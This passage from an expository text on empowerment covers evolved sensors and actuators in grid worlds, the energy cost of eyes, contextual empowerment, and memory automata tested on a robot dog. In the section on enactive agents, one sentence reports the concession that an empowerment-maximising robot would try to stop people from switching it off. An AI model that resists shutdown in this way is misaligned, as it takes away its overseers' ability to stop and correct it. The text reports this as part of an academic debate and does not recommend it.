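Both experiments use an endless square grid with a source at its centre. The same group had earlier evolved controllers in this kind of world. The source gives off a signal that weakens with distance, as a smell does. Its strength is $1/d^2$ at a distance of $d$ cells, and 2 at the source itself. In the first experiment, the agent has the same five actions as in the box world.

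The sensor is a set of sampling points at fixed positions relative to the agent. It outputs only which point has the strongest signal, with ties broken at random. A sensor with 20 points therefore has 20 possible readings. Since the signal weakens with distance, the strongest signal is at the point nearest the source.

Suppose the sensor has four points, on the cells just north, east, south and west of the agent. An agent that starts at the source can produce any of the four readings by moving in the opposite direction, so it has 2 bits of empowerment. If it starts 20 cells east of the source, the sensor gives the western reading wherever the agent goes in four steps, so its empowerment is zero.

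### Twenty readings for forty-one cells

Klyubin and colleagues allowed at most 20 sampling points, all inside a square of 21 by 21 cells centred on the agent. They scored each layout by the agent's empowerment over four steps, less a small charge for each point:

$$F=\mathfrak{E}_4-0.001\,|S|,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of points. The charge makes evolution prefer the cheaper of two layouts that are otherwise equally good.

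Each run began with five random layouts. In every generation, the five current layouts each produced five offspring with points randomly added and deleted, and the best five among parents and offspring formed the next generation. The researchers ran the search at least ten times for each starting place, with 1,000 generations per run. The table gives the empowerment of the best sensors and the results of the reverse experiment, which used the same six places.

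| Starting place | Evolved sensor, fixed moves (bits) | Evolved moves, fixed sensor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), at the source | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 10) | 3.907 | 4.000 |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 | 2.807 |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 | 2.807 |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 | 2.807 |

At the source, the sensor limits the agent. The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, so a sensor that distinguished them all would give it $\log_2 41\approx 5.36$ bits. A sensor with 20 readings can give at most $\log_2 20\approx 4.32$ bits, and the evolved sensor reaches this maximum. A layout does so if each of the 20 points is the outright winner in at least one reachable cell, and many layouts satisfy that condition. When Klyubin and colleagues repeated the search at (0, 0) and (10, 0), they got different layouts with the same score. At the other four places, they got almost the same layout every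 time.

### From a cluster to an arc

The best layouts near the source are clusters of points that cover it. As the agent moves in any direction, a different point becomes the nearest to the source, so the agent can infer from the reading roughly how far it is from the source and in which direction. Farther out, the best layouts are thin arcs, from which the agent can infer only the source's bearing.

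In *Keep Your Options Open*, the same researchers started the agent at each distance from 1 to 20 cells east of the source to find where one layout gives way to the other. Clusters scored highest up to 11 cells, and arcs scored highest from 12 onwards. Arcs had already appeared in the evolving populations at shorter distances, but with lower scores than clusters. Klyubin and colleagues compare the change to a phase transition, such as freezing, because one kind of layout replaced the other rather than gradually turning into it.

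A simplified layout helps explain the change. In it, nine points form a straight column on the western edge of the square, from four cells south of the agent's row to four cells north of it. The point nearest the source is then always the one in the source's row, so the reading gives only the agent's north-south displacement. Nine displacements are possible after four steps, so the column gives $\log_2 9\approx 3.17$ bits however far east the agent starts. A cluster does better than the column while it can cover the source, but no point may lie more than ten cells west of the agent, so the cluster cannot reach a distant source. At (20, 0) the evolved arc gets 3.248 bits, slightly more than the straight column.

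The figure of 12 cells therefore probably reflects the size of the square. If the square were about twice as wide, an agent starting at (20, 0) could cover the source with a cluster and have the same 4.32 bits as one starting at (10, 0). With no limit on the square or on the number of points, an agent could have 5.36 bits from every starting place, and there would be no separate niches for sensors to adapt to. Salge and colleagues call the general problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that can sense and do everything has the same empowerment everywhere, so it has no reason, by this measure, to prefer one place to another.

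### Evolving the moves instead

For the reverse experiment, Klyubin and colleagues gave the agent a fixed sensor whose 16 possible readings indicate the rough direction of the source. They evolved a set of up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells horizontally and four vertically. The search and scoring were otherwise the same.

At (0, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 10), the agent reached 4 bits, the maximum for 16 readings. Four actions were enough because four kinds of jump taken over four steps can lead to as many as 35 cells, even though the order of the jumps doesn't affect where the agent ends up.

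Farther from the source, the distance the agent can travel limits its empowerment. An agent that starts at (20, 0) can move at most 16 cells towards the source in four jumps, so it can never sense the source from the far side. Its empowerment falls to 2.807 bits, equivalent to seven equally likely readings. Further actions would have increased the penalty without adding control, and evolution cut the repertoire to two or three actions. With longer jumps, the agent had 4 bits of empowerment at all six positions.

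Repeated runs produced many different sets of actions with identical scores, and these sets varied far more than the sensors did. Klyubin and colleagues infer that selection acts less strongly on actuators than on sensors. They reason that an agent is free to choose its actions and can make up for an odd repertoire by combining them differently, whereas a sensor has to extract information in whatever form it occurs in the world. They expect the difference to be smaller in real animals, whose muscles and limbs take resources to build and maintain and are mechanically constrained.

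Part of the difference may come from how the researchers set up the two experiments. Sensor layouts also varied freely at (0, 0) and (10, 0), where the cap of 20 readings was the binding limit. In the actuator experiment, the fixed sensor imposed a similar cap of 16 readings, which the agent reached at three of the six places. All repertoires that can produce every available reading tie, so some of the variety would appear even if actuators had no special freedom. The researchers also argue that maximising empowerment adapts the sensor and the moves to each other, but they never let the two evolve together.

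### The price of an eye

The penalty of 0.001 bits per point is arbitrary, but its exact value hardly matters at the source, because even the twentieth point adds about 0.074 bits of empowerment, 74 times the penalty. A penalty of 0.1 bits per point, though, would have stopped the sensor at 14 points. Evolution will favour losing an organ that contributes nothing if there is any penalty for having it. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent with eyes that lives where there is no light. Its eyes always give the same reading, so it can lose them without losing any empowerment.

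Eyes use a good deal of an animal's energy, even when there is nothing to see. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (2007) estimates that keeping a fly's light-sensitive cells ready in the dark takes about 20% of the energy they use in full daylight. For a blowfly, that is about 2% of the energy its whole body uses at rest. Heras and Laughlin (2026), in *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*, weigh an eye's capacity for information against the resources it requires, much as the grid experiment does. They measure both lenses and light-sensitive cells by volume, adding extra volume to account for the energy the cells use, and find that the cells take 40 to 80% of the volume in the compound eyes of insects active by day. However, their capacity measures how much an insect can see, whether or not the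 insect had any part in causing what it sees.

Salge and colleagues illustrate the loss of sensors that use a lot of energy with fish that live in permanent darkness. The best-studied is the Mexican tetra, which has a sighted form in surface rivers and an eyeless form in caves. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) measured how much energy the cave form saves. They calculated that vision takes 15% of the energy a 1-gram sighted fish uses at rest. The share falls to 5% at 8.5 grams because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body.

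Biologists also consider explanations besides energy, which Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) review in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*. Some genes that reduce the eyes also enlarge other sense organs, so the fish may have lost their eyes as a side effect of selection for the larger organs. Or the eyes may have decayed because, in the dark, selection no longer removed the mutations that damage them. Culver and colleagues think selection and neutral mutation most likely both contributed. They also doubt that the fish save much energy by not growing eyes, since the embryos begin to grow them and the eyes degenerate later. Any large saving would come from not maintaining them.

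The cave fish are therefore consistent with the empowerment account but are only weak evidence for it. The account predicts that selection will remove eyes if they are a burden, and that eyes will drift if they are not, because losing them does not change the fish's empowerment. Any theory in which a useless organ brings no benefit makes the same predictions. A better test would be a sense that detects only things the animal cannot influence, such as the approach of a storm. Klyubin and colleagues predict that such senses tend to degenerate, although one that helps the animal predict the effects of its actions can still raise its empowerment by providing context.

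### A flash in the dark

If the agent in the dark can produce a flash that its own eyes can see, it can choose between two readings, light and no light, so it has up to 1 bit of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues accept that evolution guided by empowerment would then keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is "useful" in the ordinary sense. This is awkward for a measure they offer as a guide to survival, because an animal that used its food energy on pointless flashes would do worse than one that saved it.

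Adding a penalty for the energy the flash uses helps only if someone chooses how many bits to subtract for that energy. The eyes would be well worth keeping at 0.001 bits per reading, but would be lost at more than half a bit. The definition of empowerment doesn't set this rate.

A longer horizon answers the objection better. *Keep Your Options Open* describes a predator that loses options while it chases its prey, because the chase takes time and energy, but gains more options later because the meal prolongs its life. By the same reasoning, if the model includes the agent's energy reserves and the horizon is long enough, a flash that drains them lowers the agent's empowerment. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) uses a related idea to define an embodied agent as something that drifts towards death unless it acts to prevent it. On this view,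 control over the future is worth having because it makes the agent more likely to meet its body's later needs.

That is a reason to value control in general, but it doesn't show that every bit of control is worth the resources it takes. A harmless flash that takes almost no resources would still count as much as a bit that decides whether the agent eats.

*Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* (2020) describes cave fish that have lost their eyes but still generate electric fields to sense their surroundings. Generating these fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy budget. The ability to vary the field and sense the variation would count towards a fish's empowerment, but the field is presumably worth that much energy because the fish uses it to learn about everything else.

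### Eyes evolved for a task

One way to exclude useless control is to score agents on a task. Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, evolved the eyes of simulated agents this way, starting from a single eye with one light-sensitive cell. An outer loop varied the number, position and resolution of the eyes. For each new design, an inner loop trained an agent from scratch to use its eyes, by trial and error with rewards. Whether the design survived depended on the reward its agent received.

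One task was to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most of these agents had seven small eyes spread around the body, with four cells each. In the other task, agents had to pick out food from similar-looking objects, and they evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 cells each. As in the gradient world, a change of circumstances produced a different kind of sensor, not just a better or worse version of the same one. Tiwary and colleagues also found that a larger neural network cannot make up for the limits that poor eyesight places on performance.

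Salge and colleagues had hypothesized that natural evolution increases the empowerment of organisms. They suggested testing this by evolving agents for some other purpose and checking whether their empowerment rises, a test that would suit the agents here. The gradient experiments can't serve as this test because they selected for empowerment.

Engineers now often design a robot's body and its controller together. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), a survey of this work, reports that agents designed this way outperform agents with fixed bodies, though many questions remain open. Here too, people choose the tasks and the building blocks.

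### Who chooses the candidates

Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke object to this kind of design on principle. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which holds that living things give their surroundings meaning by working to stay alive. In their view, when a designer specifies what is good or bad for an agent, those values are the designer's, and nothing matters to the agent itself.

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016), reply that empowerment is different because it depends only on how the agent's own actions affect its own sensor readings, and attaches no meaning to either. They tie it to survival by treating zero empowerment as a kind of death. An agent that can no longer affect anything it senses cannot rescue itself, so it has to keep its empowerment above zero to be able to go on maintaining it. They accept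 that a robot built on this principle would try to stop people from switching it off. They also concede that empowerment does not by itself make an agent's existence precarious, so the designer has to build in that precariousness or create conditions in which it will arise.

Their reply concerns where an agent's values come from. It doesn't explain the origin of the agent's possible sensors, all of which the researchers supplied in the gradient world. Evolution could move the sampling points, but it could not have produced a sensor that reported the signal's strength, or one that responded to something other than the signal. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, regards it as a general failing of artificial evolution that simulated organisms cannot develop ways of interacting with their world beyond those the designer has provided. Tiwary and colleagues' scheme can describe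 more than $10^{20}$ designs, but all of them are arrangements of eyes.

Evolution has occasionally escaped this limit in physical hardware. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe how an evolutionary search over real electronic circuits produced what was essentially a radio. The experimenters had not assigned fixed functions to the components, which were sensitive to many influences from their surroundings. Bird and Layzell conclude that only unconstrained physical systems in real environments, not simulations, can construct truly novel sensors.

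We could compute empowerment for such a device as easily as for a simulated sensor, since the calculation requires only a list of actions and readings. But someone has to write that list, and they won't include a circuit that has become a radio until a person notices what it is picking up.

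## Acting without knowing the state of the world

In the box and gradient worlds, Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment from a known starting place. An agent that doesn't know its starting place often has less control, even with the same body and sensor. Capdepuy shows how much less in two worlds small enough to work through by hand.

In the first world, the surroundings contain a hidden coin that shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its next reading is the exclusive-or of its choice and the coin, which is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Whatever the agent chooses, the reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its empowerment is zero. If the agent knows what the coin shows, it can choose its next reading, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

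The second world is a line of three cells. The agent can step left, step right or stay, and it also stays if it tries to step past either end. Its sensor shows exactly which cell it is in after the move. From the middle cell it can reach all three, so its empowerment there is $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits. From either end it can reach two, which gives 1 bit.

Now put the agent at one end or the other with equal chance, without telling it which. Its actions then lead to these readings:

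| Action | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Stay | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Step right | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After each action, two readings are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The agent does best by choosing the three actions equally often, which makes the three readings equally likely. Its empowerment is therefore $\log_2 3-1\approx 0.58$ bits, compared with 1 bit if it knows which end it is at.

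### Context and contextual empowerment

The coin and the starting cell are examples of context, which is anything the agent knows before it acts that bears on what its actions will do. Klyubin and colleagues allow any variables in the causal network to serve as a context $C$, provided that the actions under study don't affect them. They define contextual empowerment as the average of the empowerment in each context, weighted by how often that context occurs. With $A$ for the action (or sequence of actions) and $S$ for the later reading, it is

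$$\mathfrak{E}(C)=\sum_c p(c)\max_{p(a\mid c)} I(A;S\mid C=c).$$

A context never lowers this average below the context-free value, because the agent can always ignore it. Let $p^*$ be the best action distribution for an agent without the context. If the agent keeps using $p^*$ in every context, its actions are independent of $C$, and

$$I(A;S\mid C)=I(A;S,C)\ge I(A;S).$$

The reading and the context together provide at least as much information about the action as the reading alone. Choosing the best distribution for each context can only raise the left-hand side.

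The guarantee holds for the average but not for each context. The tap whose boiler lights half the time had a capacity of 0.32 bits. If the bather can hear whether the boiler has lit, her empowerment is 1 bit when it has and zero when it hasn't, an average of 0.5 bits. On a day when the boiler doesn't light, knowing this lowers her empowerment from 0.32 bits to zero.

An agent that uses empowerment to decide where to go needs a separate empowerment value for each state. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) explains that context-free empowerment blends the effects of actions in different states before computing a single capacity. The paper's empowerment-driven agent compares the states that each action might lead to and picks the action with the highest expected empowerment afterwards. At the left end of the three-cell line, it would step right.

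A context is useful to an agent only if the effects of its actions depend on the state of the world. On a line of two cells, stepping left always ends in the left cell and stepping right in the right cell, so the agent has 1 bit of control with or without a context. A context also adds nothing on the three-cell line if the agent can jump straight to any cell it chooses, because it then has 1.58 bits from every cell.

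Knowledge alone doesn't give an agent control, as with the camera bolted to a wall. Csaky proves that, conversely, an agent can have any amount of empowerment while learning nothing about a hidden variable.

Capdepuy, following Klyubin's thesis, calls a context maximal if no other context raises empowerment more, and ideal if it is the smallest maximal context. The full state of the world is always a maximal context but may contain far more than the agent needs. On the two-cell line, the ideal context has a single value, which is the same as having no context.

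### Reading more correctly and choosing differently

Capdepuy distinguishes a passive and an active way in which a context helps an agent. In the passive case, the agent takes the same actions as before but can tell better from its sensor reading what those actions did. In the active case, it also chooses its actions according to the context.

Suppose the agent at an unknown end of the three-cell line still uses its three actions equally often, but now learns which end it started from. At the left end, stepping left and staying both lead to the left cell, and stepping right leads to the middle. The two readings have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so their entropy is 0.92 bits. By symmetry, the right end gives the same value. The passive gain is therefore $0.92-0.58$, which is exactly one third of a bit before rounding. All of it comes from the middle cell, which the agent reads one time in three.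 Without the context, that reading could mean a step right from the left end or a step left from the right end, and knowing the starting end removes this 1 bit of uncertainty.

The agent gets the full 1 bit by changing how often it takes each action. At both ends of the line, staying has the same result as walking into the end, so the agent can stop choosing to stay and take each of the two steps half the time. The same change would reduce the empowerment of an agent without the context from 0.58 to 0.5 bits.

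This last gain doesn't require the agent to act differently at the two ends, since the same even mix of steps is best at both. It only has to choose its mix knowing that it will have the context when it reads its sensor. Capdepuy's full ordering allows for this intermediate case:

$$\max_{p(a)}I(A;S)\;\le\; I_{p^*}(A;S\mid C)\;\le\;\max_{p(a)}I(A;S\mid C)\;\le\;\max_{p(a\mid c)}I(A;S\mid C).$$

All four quantities differ if the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three cells:

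| | Either end equally likely | Any cell equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.58 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Same actions, read with the context | 0.92 bits | 1.00 bits |
| One new mix of actions for all contexts | 1.00 bits | 1.16 bits |
| A separate mix for each context | 1.00 bits | 1.19 bits |

In the middle cell, staying leads to a reading that neither step can produce, so the agent should stay one time in three. At the ends it should never choose to stay. An agent that has to use the same action probabilities in every cell should choose to stay about 24% of the time, and it loses a few hundredths of a bit.

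### How much a context can add

Capdepuy's first result on the size of the gain is that the total is at least the passive gain at the context-free optimum. If $\Delta$ is the total gain, then

$$\Delta\;\ge\; I_{p^*}(A;S\mid C)-I_{p^*}(A;S)=I_{p^*}(A;C\mid S).$$

The inequality holds because the agent can keep its old actions. The equality follows from splitting $I(A;S,C)$ in two ways, as in the proof about the sensorimotor channel, and using the independence of $A$ and $C$ under $p^*$. The right-hand side is how much the context reveals about the action once the agent has the reading.

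The second result limits this passive gain to the information the context holds about the initial state of the world, $R$:

$$I_{p^*}(A;C\mid S)\le I(C;R).$$

Capdepuy proves this by splitting the context into pure noise and a part that contains only facts about the world. Such a split isn't always possible. If the agent has a report of the hidden coin that is right three times in four, the report holds 0.19 bits about the coin, but nobody can separate it into a reliable part and a random part. The bound is still correct, and a shorter argument avoids the split:

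$$I(A;C\mid S)\le I(C;A,S)\le I(C;A,R)=I(C;R).$$

The middle step follows from the data-processing inequality, since the context is related to the reading only through the state and the action. The last step holds because the agent chooses its action independently of both $C$ and $R$.

In the exclusive-or world, the unreliable report raises empowerment from zero to 0.19 bits, which equals the limit. Every mix of actions gives zero without the context, so the calculation uses the even mix as $p^*$. On the three-cell line with an unknown end, the context provides 1 bit of information about the world, but the passive gain is only a third of a bit.

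Capdepuy found no upper limit on the total gain. In an experiment with an agent walking on a grid, the gain appeared to stay below the amount of information the context captured. He suggested testing other worlds to see whether this holds generally.

Jafar shows in *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information*, work first presented in 2005, that $n$ bits about the state of a communication channel can add at most $n$ bits to its capacity if only the receiver gets them, but a single bit can add any amount if the sender gets it.

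Jafar's example can be restated as an agent pressing keys on a keyboard with $2N$ numbered keys. Before each press, a hidden coin flip determines whether the even or the odd keys work. Each working key produces a different reading, while all dead keys produce the same blank one. An agent that doesn't know the result of the flip has $\tfrac12\log_2(2N)$ bits of empowerment, because on average half its presses hit dead keys. An agent that knows the result has $\log_2(N+1)$ bits, because it can choose among $N$ different readings from the working keys and the blank from any dead one.

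| Number of keys | Coin unknown | Same presses, read with the coin known | Presses chosen by the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 bits | 1.50 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 128 | 3.50 bits | 4.00 bits | 6.02 bits |
| 2,048 | 5.50 bits | 6.00 bits | 10.00 bits |

The passive gain stays at half a bit as the number of keys increases, but the active gain grows because the agent can avoid more dead keys. With 2,048 keys, one bit of context adds 4.5 bits of control, so the limit Capdepuy saw on the grid does not hold in general.

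No context can raise empowerment above what knowledge of the full state would allow. Capdepuy also proves that even with that knowledge, empowerment cannot exceed the capacity of the sensor channel, or the capacity of the motor channel when the agent knows the state. Knowing the starting state can therefore raise the motor channel's limit but not the sensor channel's.

One bit of information about the state of the world can be enough to give an agent some control. *State-Dependent DMC with a Causal Helper* (Lapidoth and Wang, 2023) proves that a sender who receives a one-bit description of the channel's current state can achieve a capacity above zero whenever the capacity would be above zero if both the sender and the receiver knew the state fully. If full knowledge gives any control, there must be some state in which two actions produce readings with different probabilities. The bit indicates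 whether the world is in that state. If it is, the agent chooses between the two actions, and otherwise it always takes the same action. Its choice then affects the readings, though perhaps only slightly if the state is rare.

### Keeping the context until the reading arrives

Engineers distinguish between side information available to only the sender, only the receiver, or both. Capdepuy points out that these distinctions are unnecessary in the perception-action loop because the agent is both sender and receiver, so the only distinction left is whether it has the context.

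This assumes that the agent still has the context after acting, because the conditional information $I(A;S\mid C)$ uses the context both when the agent acts and when it later reads its sensor. Suppose the agent knows it is at the left end of the line, steps right, and then forgets where it started. It can no longer tell from the reading "middle" whether it stepped right or left.

How much control an agent loses by forgetting the context depends on the world. An agent that knows the context only when it acts can choose between plans that each specify an action for every context. At an unknown end of the line, "go to the middle" and "stay at the end" are two such plans. The agent can tell from the reading which plan it followed, even after forgetting where it started, so it keeps its full 1 bit of control over the outcome. In the exclusive-or world, the agent can also produce whichever reading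 it wants, even if it forgets the coin after acting.

If the agent might have started in any of the three cells, forgetting does reduce its control, from 1.19 to 1.04 bits. It could have reached either end from the middle, but could not have crossed from one end to the other. A reading of "left" may mean that the agent chose the left end, or only that it started there. It needs to remember its starting cell to tell which.

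Information that comes too late to affect an action can still help the agent interpret the result. Lapidoth and Wang give an example that we can picture as a switch connected to one of four lamps. The connection changes at random from step to step. The connected lamp shows the position of the switch, and the other three flicker at random. Someone who knows the connections can give the agent one yes-or-no hint per step. If each hint concerns only the current step, it can at best narrow the four lamps to two, for a capacity of 0.5 bits per step. A better scheme uses two hints in a row to identify the lamp connected on the first step and gives no information about the second. The agent then gets 1 bit from the first step and 0.22 bits from the second, or 0.61 bits per step on average. The second hint arrives after the agent has used the switch on the first step, so the agent benefits only if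 it remembers what the lamps showed then.

Most agents have no helper and cannot observe the full state. Their own history of actions and sensor readings is the best context they have, and it limits what they can know about the present state. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) condense this history into a belief, a set of probabilities for the parts of the world the agent cannot see. Their simulated agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It always knows its position and remaining energy, but it has to stand on a source to find out whether it has food.

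Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculate five-step empowerment given the agent's position, energy and belief. The belief affects the result because eating raises the agent's energy, which is one of its readings. If the agent is unsure whether a food source is full, it can't predict its energy after going there, so the effects of its actions are harder to tell apart. In the simulations, the agent guided by empowerment walked to one source and stayed nearby. The other source was too far away for a five-step calculation to include.

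The agent's belief also goes out of date. In one version of this world, a full source stays full with probability 0.8 at each step, and an empty one refills with probability 0.2. If an agent leaves a source it knows to be full, it should believe the source is full with probability 0.8 after one step and 0.54 after five. After the eight steps it takes to reach the opposite corner, the probability is 0.51, which is hardly better than a guess.

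## A robot dog and a grid walker that learn what to remember

An agent's history of actions and readings serves as its context, but it soon grows too long to use. A robot with four possible moves and nine possible readings adds one of 36 combinations to its history at every step, so there are up to $36^{10}$, or about 3.7 million billion, histories of ten steps. The robot couldn't keep a separate entry for each. It would also never encounter most of them, so it couldn't learn what its actions do after each one.

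Klyubin and colleagues suggest giving such an agent a context automaton, a small machine that condenses the history as it goes along. The automaton has a fixed number of states. After each action it moves to a new state, which depends on its present state, the action and the reading that followed:

$$c_{t+1}=f(c_t,\,a_t,\,s_{t+1}).$$

The function $f$ is a table with one entry for every combination of the three, and the agent uses the current state as its context. Klyubin and colleagues score an automaton by how much it raises contextual empowerment above the context-free value. The agent can estimate both values from its own records, so nobody has to tell it which hidden facts about the world matter.

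For a simple example, suppose the hidden coin in the exclusive-or world now has a one in ten chance of turning over at each step and otherwise keeps its face. The exclusive-or of the last action and the reading that followed gives the face the coin showed, and a two-state automaton can record it. Since the coin has probably not turned over, the agent gets $1-0.47=0.53$ bits of empowerment, compared with zero without the automaton. The automaton's table has to use both the action and the reading, because if the agent acts at random, neither alone is related to the coin.

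*Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) describes agents in the same form. An agent uses one rule to choose an action based on its memory state, and another to update that state based on the old state, the action and what it then observes.

### The dog and the book

Klyubin and colleagues tried the idea on AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The dog lay on a desk, and every two seconds it set the tilt of its head to a random angle. An infrared sensor in the head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, up to about a metre, with some noise from reflections off the desk. The researchers put a book in front of the dog for 100 actions out of every 200. They stopped after 1,000 actions, a little over half an hour, and worked from the recorded data after that.

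They sorted the tilts and the distances into equal bins, trying every number of bins from 2 to 15 for each. For each of the 196 combinations, they ran an evolutionary search for the two-state automaton that gave the most empowerment.

| What the dog has as context | Empowerment over all combinations of bins (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 to 2.03 |
| Whether the book is there | 0.61 to 2.15 |
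| The state of the best automaton | 0.56 to 2.15 |

Most of the variation within each row comes from the number of bins, since two bins can carry at most 1 bit and fifteen can carry 3.9. A fair comparison keeps the bins the same and varies only the context. In those comparisons, when knowing about the book made a clear difference, the search tended to find an automaton that gained nearly as much.

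A two-state table can do this because the book stays put for 100 actions at a time. At some tilts, the sensor gives a short distance only if the book is there. At those tilts, the automaton can go to one state after a short distance and to the other after a long one. At tilts where the book doesn't affect the reading, it can stay in its current state.

The search had no record of the book, but the automaton came to track it because the book changes how a tilt affects the reading. If the researchers had switched a radio on and off instead, the dog's infrared readings would have been the same either way, and tracking the radio would not have helped any automaton. Klyubin and colleagues describe the automaton as a kind of extra sensor that the agent builds for itself, and say that it gives the dog's actions a rudimentary "meaning". "Meaning" is a strong word for one bit of memory, but the experiment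 does support the narrower idea that an agent can pick out a fact about its surroundings using only its own records, by testing which facts improve its control.

### Lucky matches

The researchers did not score the automata on empowerment alone. They subtracted a penalty,

$$\mathfrak{E}(C)-\beta\, I(A;C),\qquad \beta=1,$$

where $I(A;C)$ is the mutual information between the automaton's state and the tilt that comes next. The calculation of contextual empowerment assumes that the two are independent. Random tilts guarantee this in the long run, but in 1,000 samples a state can happen to coincide with certain tilts. With 15 bins each for tilt and distance, the table has 450 entries and there are $2^{450}$ ways to fill it, so a search is likely to find some lucky matches. The penalty makes them less attractive.

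Some effects of the small sample remain. Splitting 1,000 samples between two states leaves fewer for each, and a channel estimated from few samples tends to look more reliable than it is. By the usual approximation, a label assigned by coin toss could seem to add as much as 0.14 bits with the finest bins, about the gap between the tops of the ranges in the table. The estimate for the book itself is inflated in the same way. Klyubin and colleagues also used the same recording to find their automata and to score them, so scoring them on a second recording would have been a stricter test.

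The setup favored the method in other ways, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They made the book the only external influence on the dog's empowerment and gave the automaton two states to match the book's two conditions. The two-second wait kept earlier tilts from influencing the reading, so the search did not have to separate the effects of successive actions. The dog also never used its new context to decide what to do.

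### Feeling for walls

Capdepuy used the method in a simulated room of 8 by 8 cells, where an agent's movements change what its next action will do. The agent steps north, east, south or west, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. It senses only whether there is a wall directly next to it in each of these four directions. This gives nine possible readings: no wall, one of the four walls, or one of the four corners. The agent senses no wall in 36 of the 64 cells.

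Capdepuy had the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and used the record to estimate its one-step empowerment. Without a context, the agent has 0.25 bits of empowerment. A step north makes it more likely to feel the north wall and rules out feeling the south wall, but most of the time it feels nothing whichever way it goes.

Capdepuy then searched for automata with six states. Scoring each candidate by its contextual empowerment is slow because the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm must run separately for every state. He compared this with a faster score, the passive gain at the context-free optimum, which is a lower limit on the total gain. The faster score took 1.72 milliseconds per candidate instead of 13.01, and after 1,000 candidates both searches had gained the same average of about 0.093 bits.

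| Context | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Best six-state automaton, scored by empowerment | 0.42 |
| Best six-state automaton, scored by the passive gain | 0.53 |
| Last action and current reading | 0.69 |
| Exact cell | 0.90 |

The first four values are Capdepuy's, and the last follows from counting the readings the agent can reach from each cell. In the automaton with 0.42 bits, most states correspond to the area around one of the corners. The one with 0.53 bits tracks only how far east or west the agent is. Capdepuy calls it atypical and attributes it to chance. In his sample, the best context-free mix of actions happened to favour steps east and west, so the score that takes less computation favoured automata that tracked east-west position.

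Neither automaton is close to the best that six states allow. An automaton with one state for "no wall", one for each of the four walls and one for all the corners together would get 0.66 bits. It would choose its next state from the current reading alone. The evolved automata could have worked this way, since the current reading is one of their inputs, but the table has 216 entries with six choices for each, and the searches didn't find this solution.

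The 0.69 bits in the fourth row require no memory either. During a random walk, all 64 cells are equally likely. If the agent has just stepped north and senses no wall, it is equally likely to be in any of the 36 cells away from the walls, whether or not it remembers the step. The same holds along a wall, and in a corner the reading identifies the cell. So remembering the last action gives the agent no information about its location beyond the current reading.

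Memory begins to matter when the agent uses it to count its moves. Each corner gives a different sensor reading and no move is random, so once the agent has touched a corner, it can keep track of its exact cell. This takes an automaton with 64 states and raises empowerment from 0.69 to 0.90 bits. The gain comes mostly from cells one step from a wall, where the agent can't yet sense the wall but now knows which move will reach it.

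### Squeezing the history through a bottleneck

Instead of searching through automata at random, Capdepuy also worked out what a good context should look like when memory is limited. He adapted the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek published in 1999 for compressing data. In the original, one has some data and a label to predict from it, and looks for a summary that keeps as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about everything else. Capdepuy replaced the label with the agent's control. If $X$ is the recent history of actions and readings and $C$ is the summary, the aim is to maximise

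$$\mathfrak{E}(C)-\lambda\, I(X;C).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much control an additional bit of history must add to be worth keeping. At $\lambda=0.1$, it must add at least a tenth of a bit.

The method works by repeated improvement:

1. Let the agent act at random, and record how often each history $x$ occurs and how often each reading $s$ follows each action $a$ after that history.
2. Choose the number of context states. Give every history a random probability of belonging to each state, and give each state a random mix of actions.
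3. Improve the mix of actions in each state with one round of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.
4. For every history and every state, calculate how well that history would fare if the agent filed it there:
$$d(x,c)=\sum_{a,s}p(a\mid c)\,p(s\mid a,x)\log\frac{p(a\mid s,c)}{p(a\mid c)}.$$
The fraction compares how likely an action seems after the reading with how likely it was before. The score is high if the readings that follow this history, interpreted by the standards of state $c$, correctly point back to the action.
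5. Reassign the histories, making $p(c\mid x)$ proportional to $p(c)\,e^{d(x,c)/\lambda}$.
6. Return to step 3 until the assignments have almost stopped changing. Then start again from other random assignments, since the procedure can settle on a solution that is only locally the best.

In the room with walls, Capdepuy used six states and $\lambda=0.01$. With $\lambda$ this small, a state that scores 0.05 higher than another gets about 150 times the weight, so each history is assigned almost entirely to one state. A second version of the algorithm uses the score that takes less computation and skips step 3.

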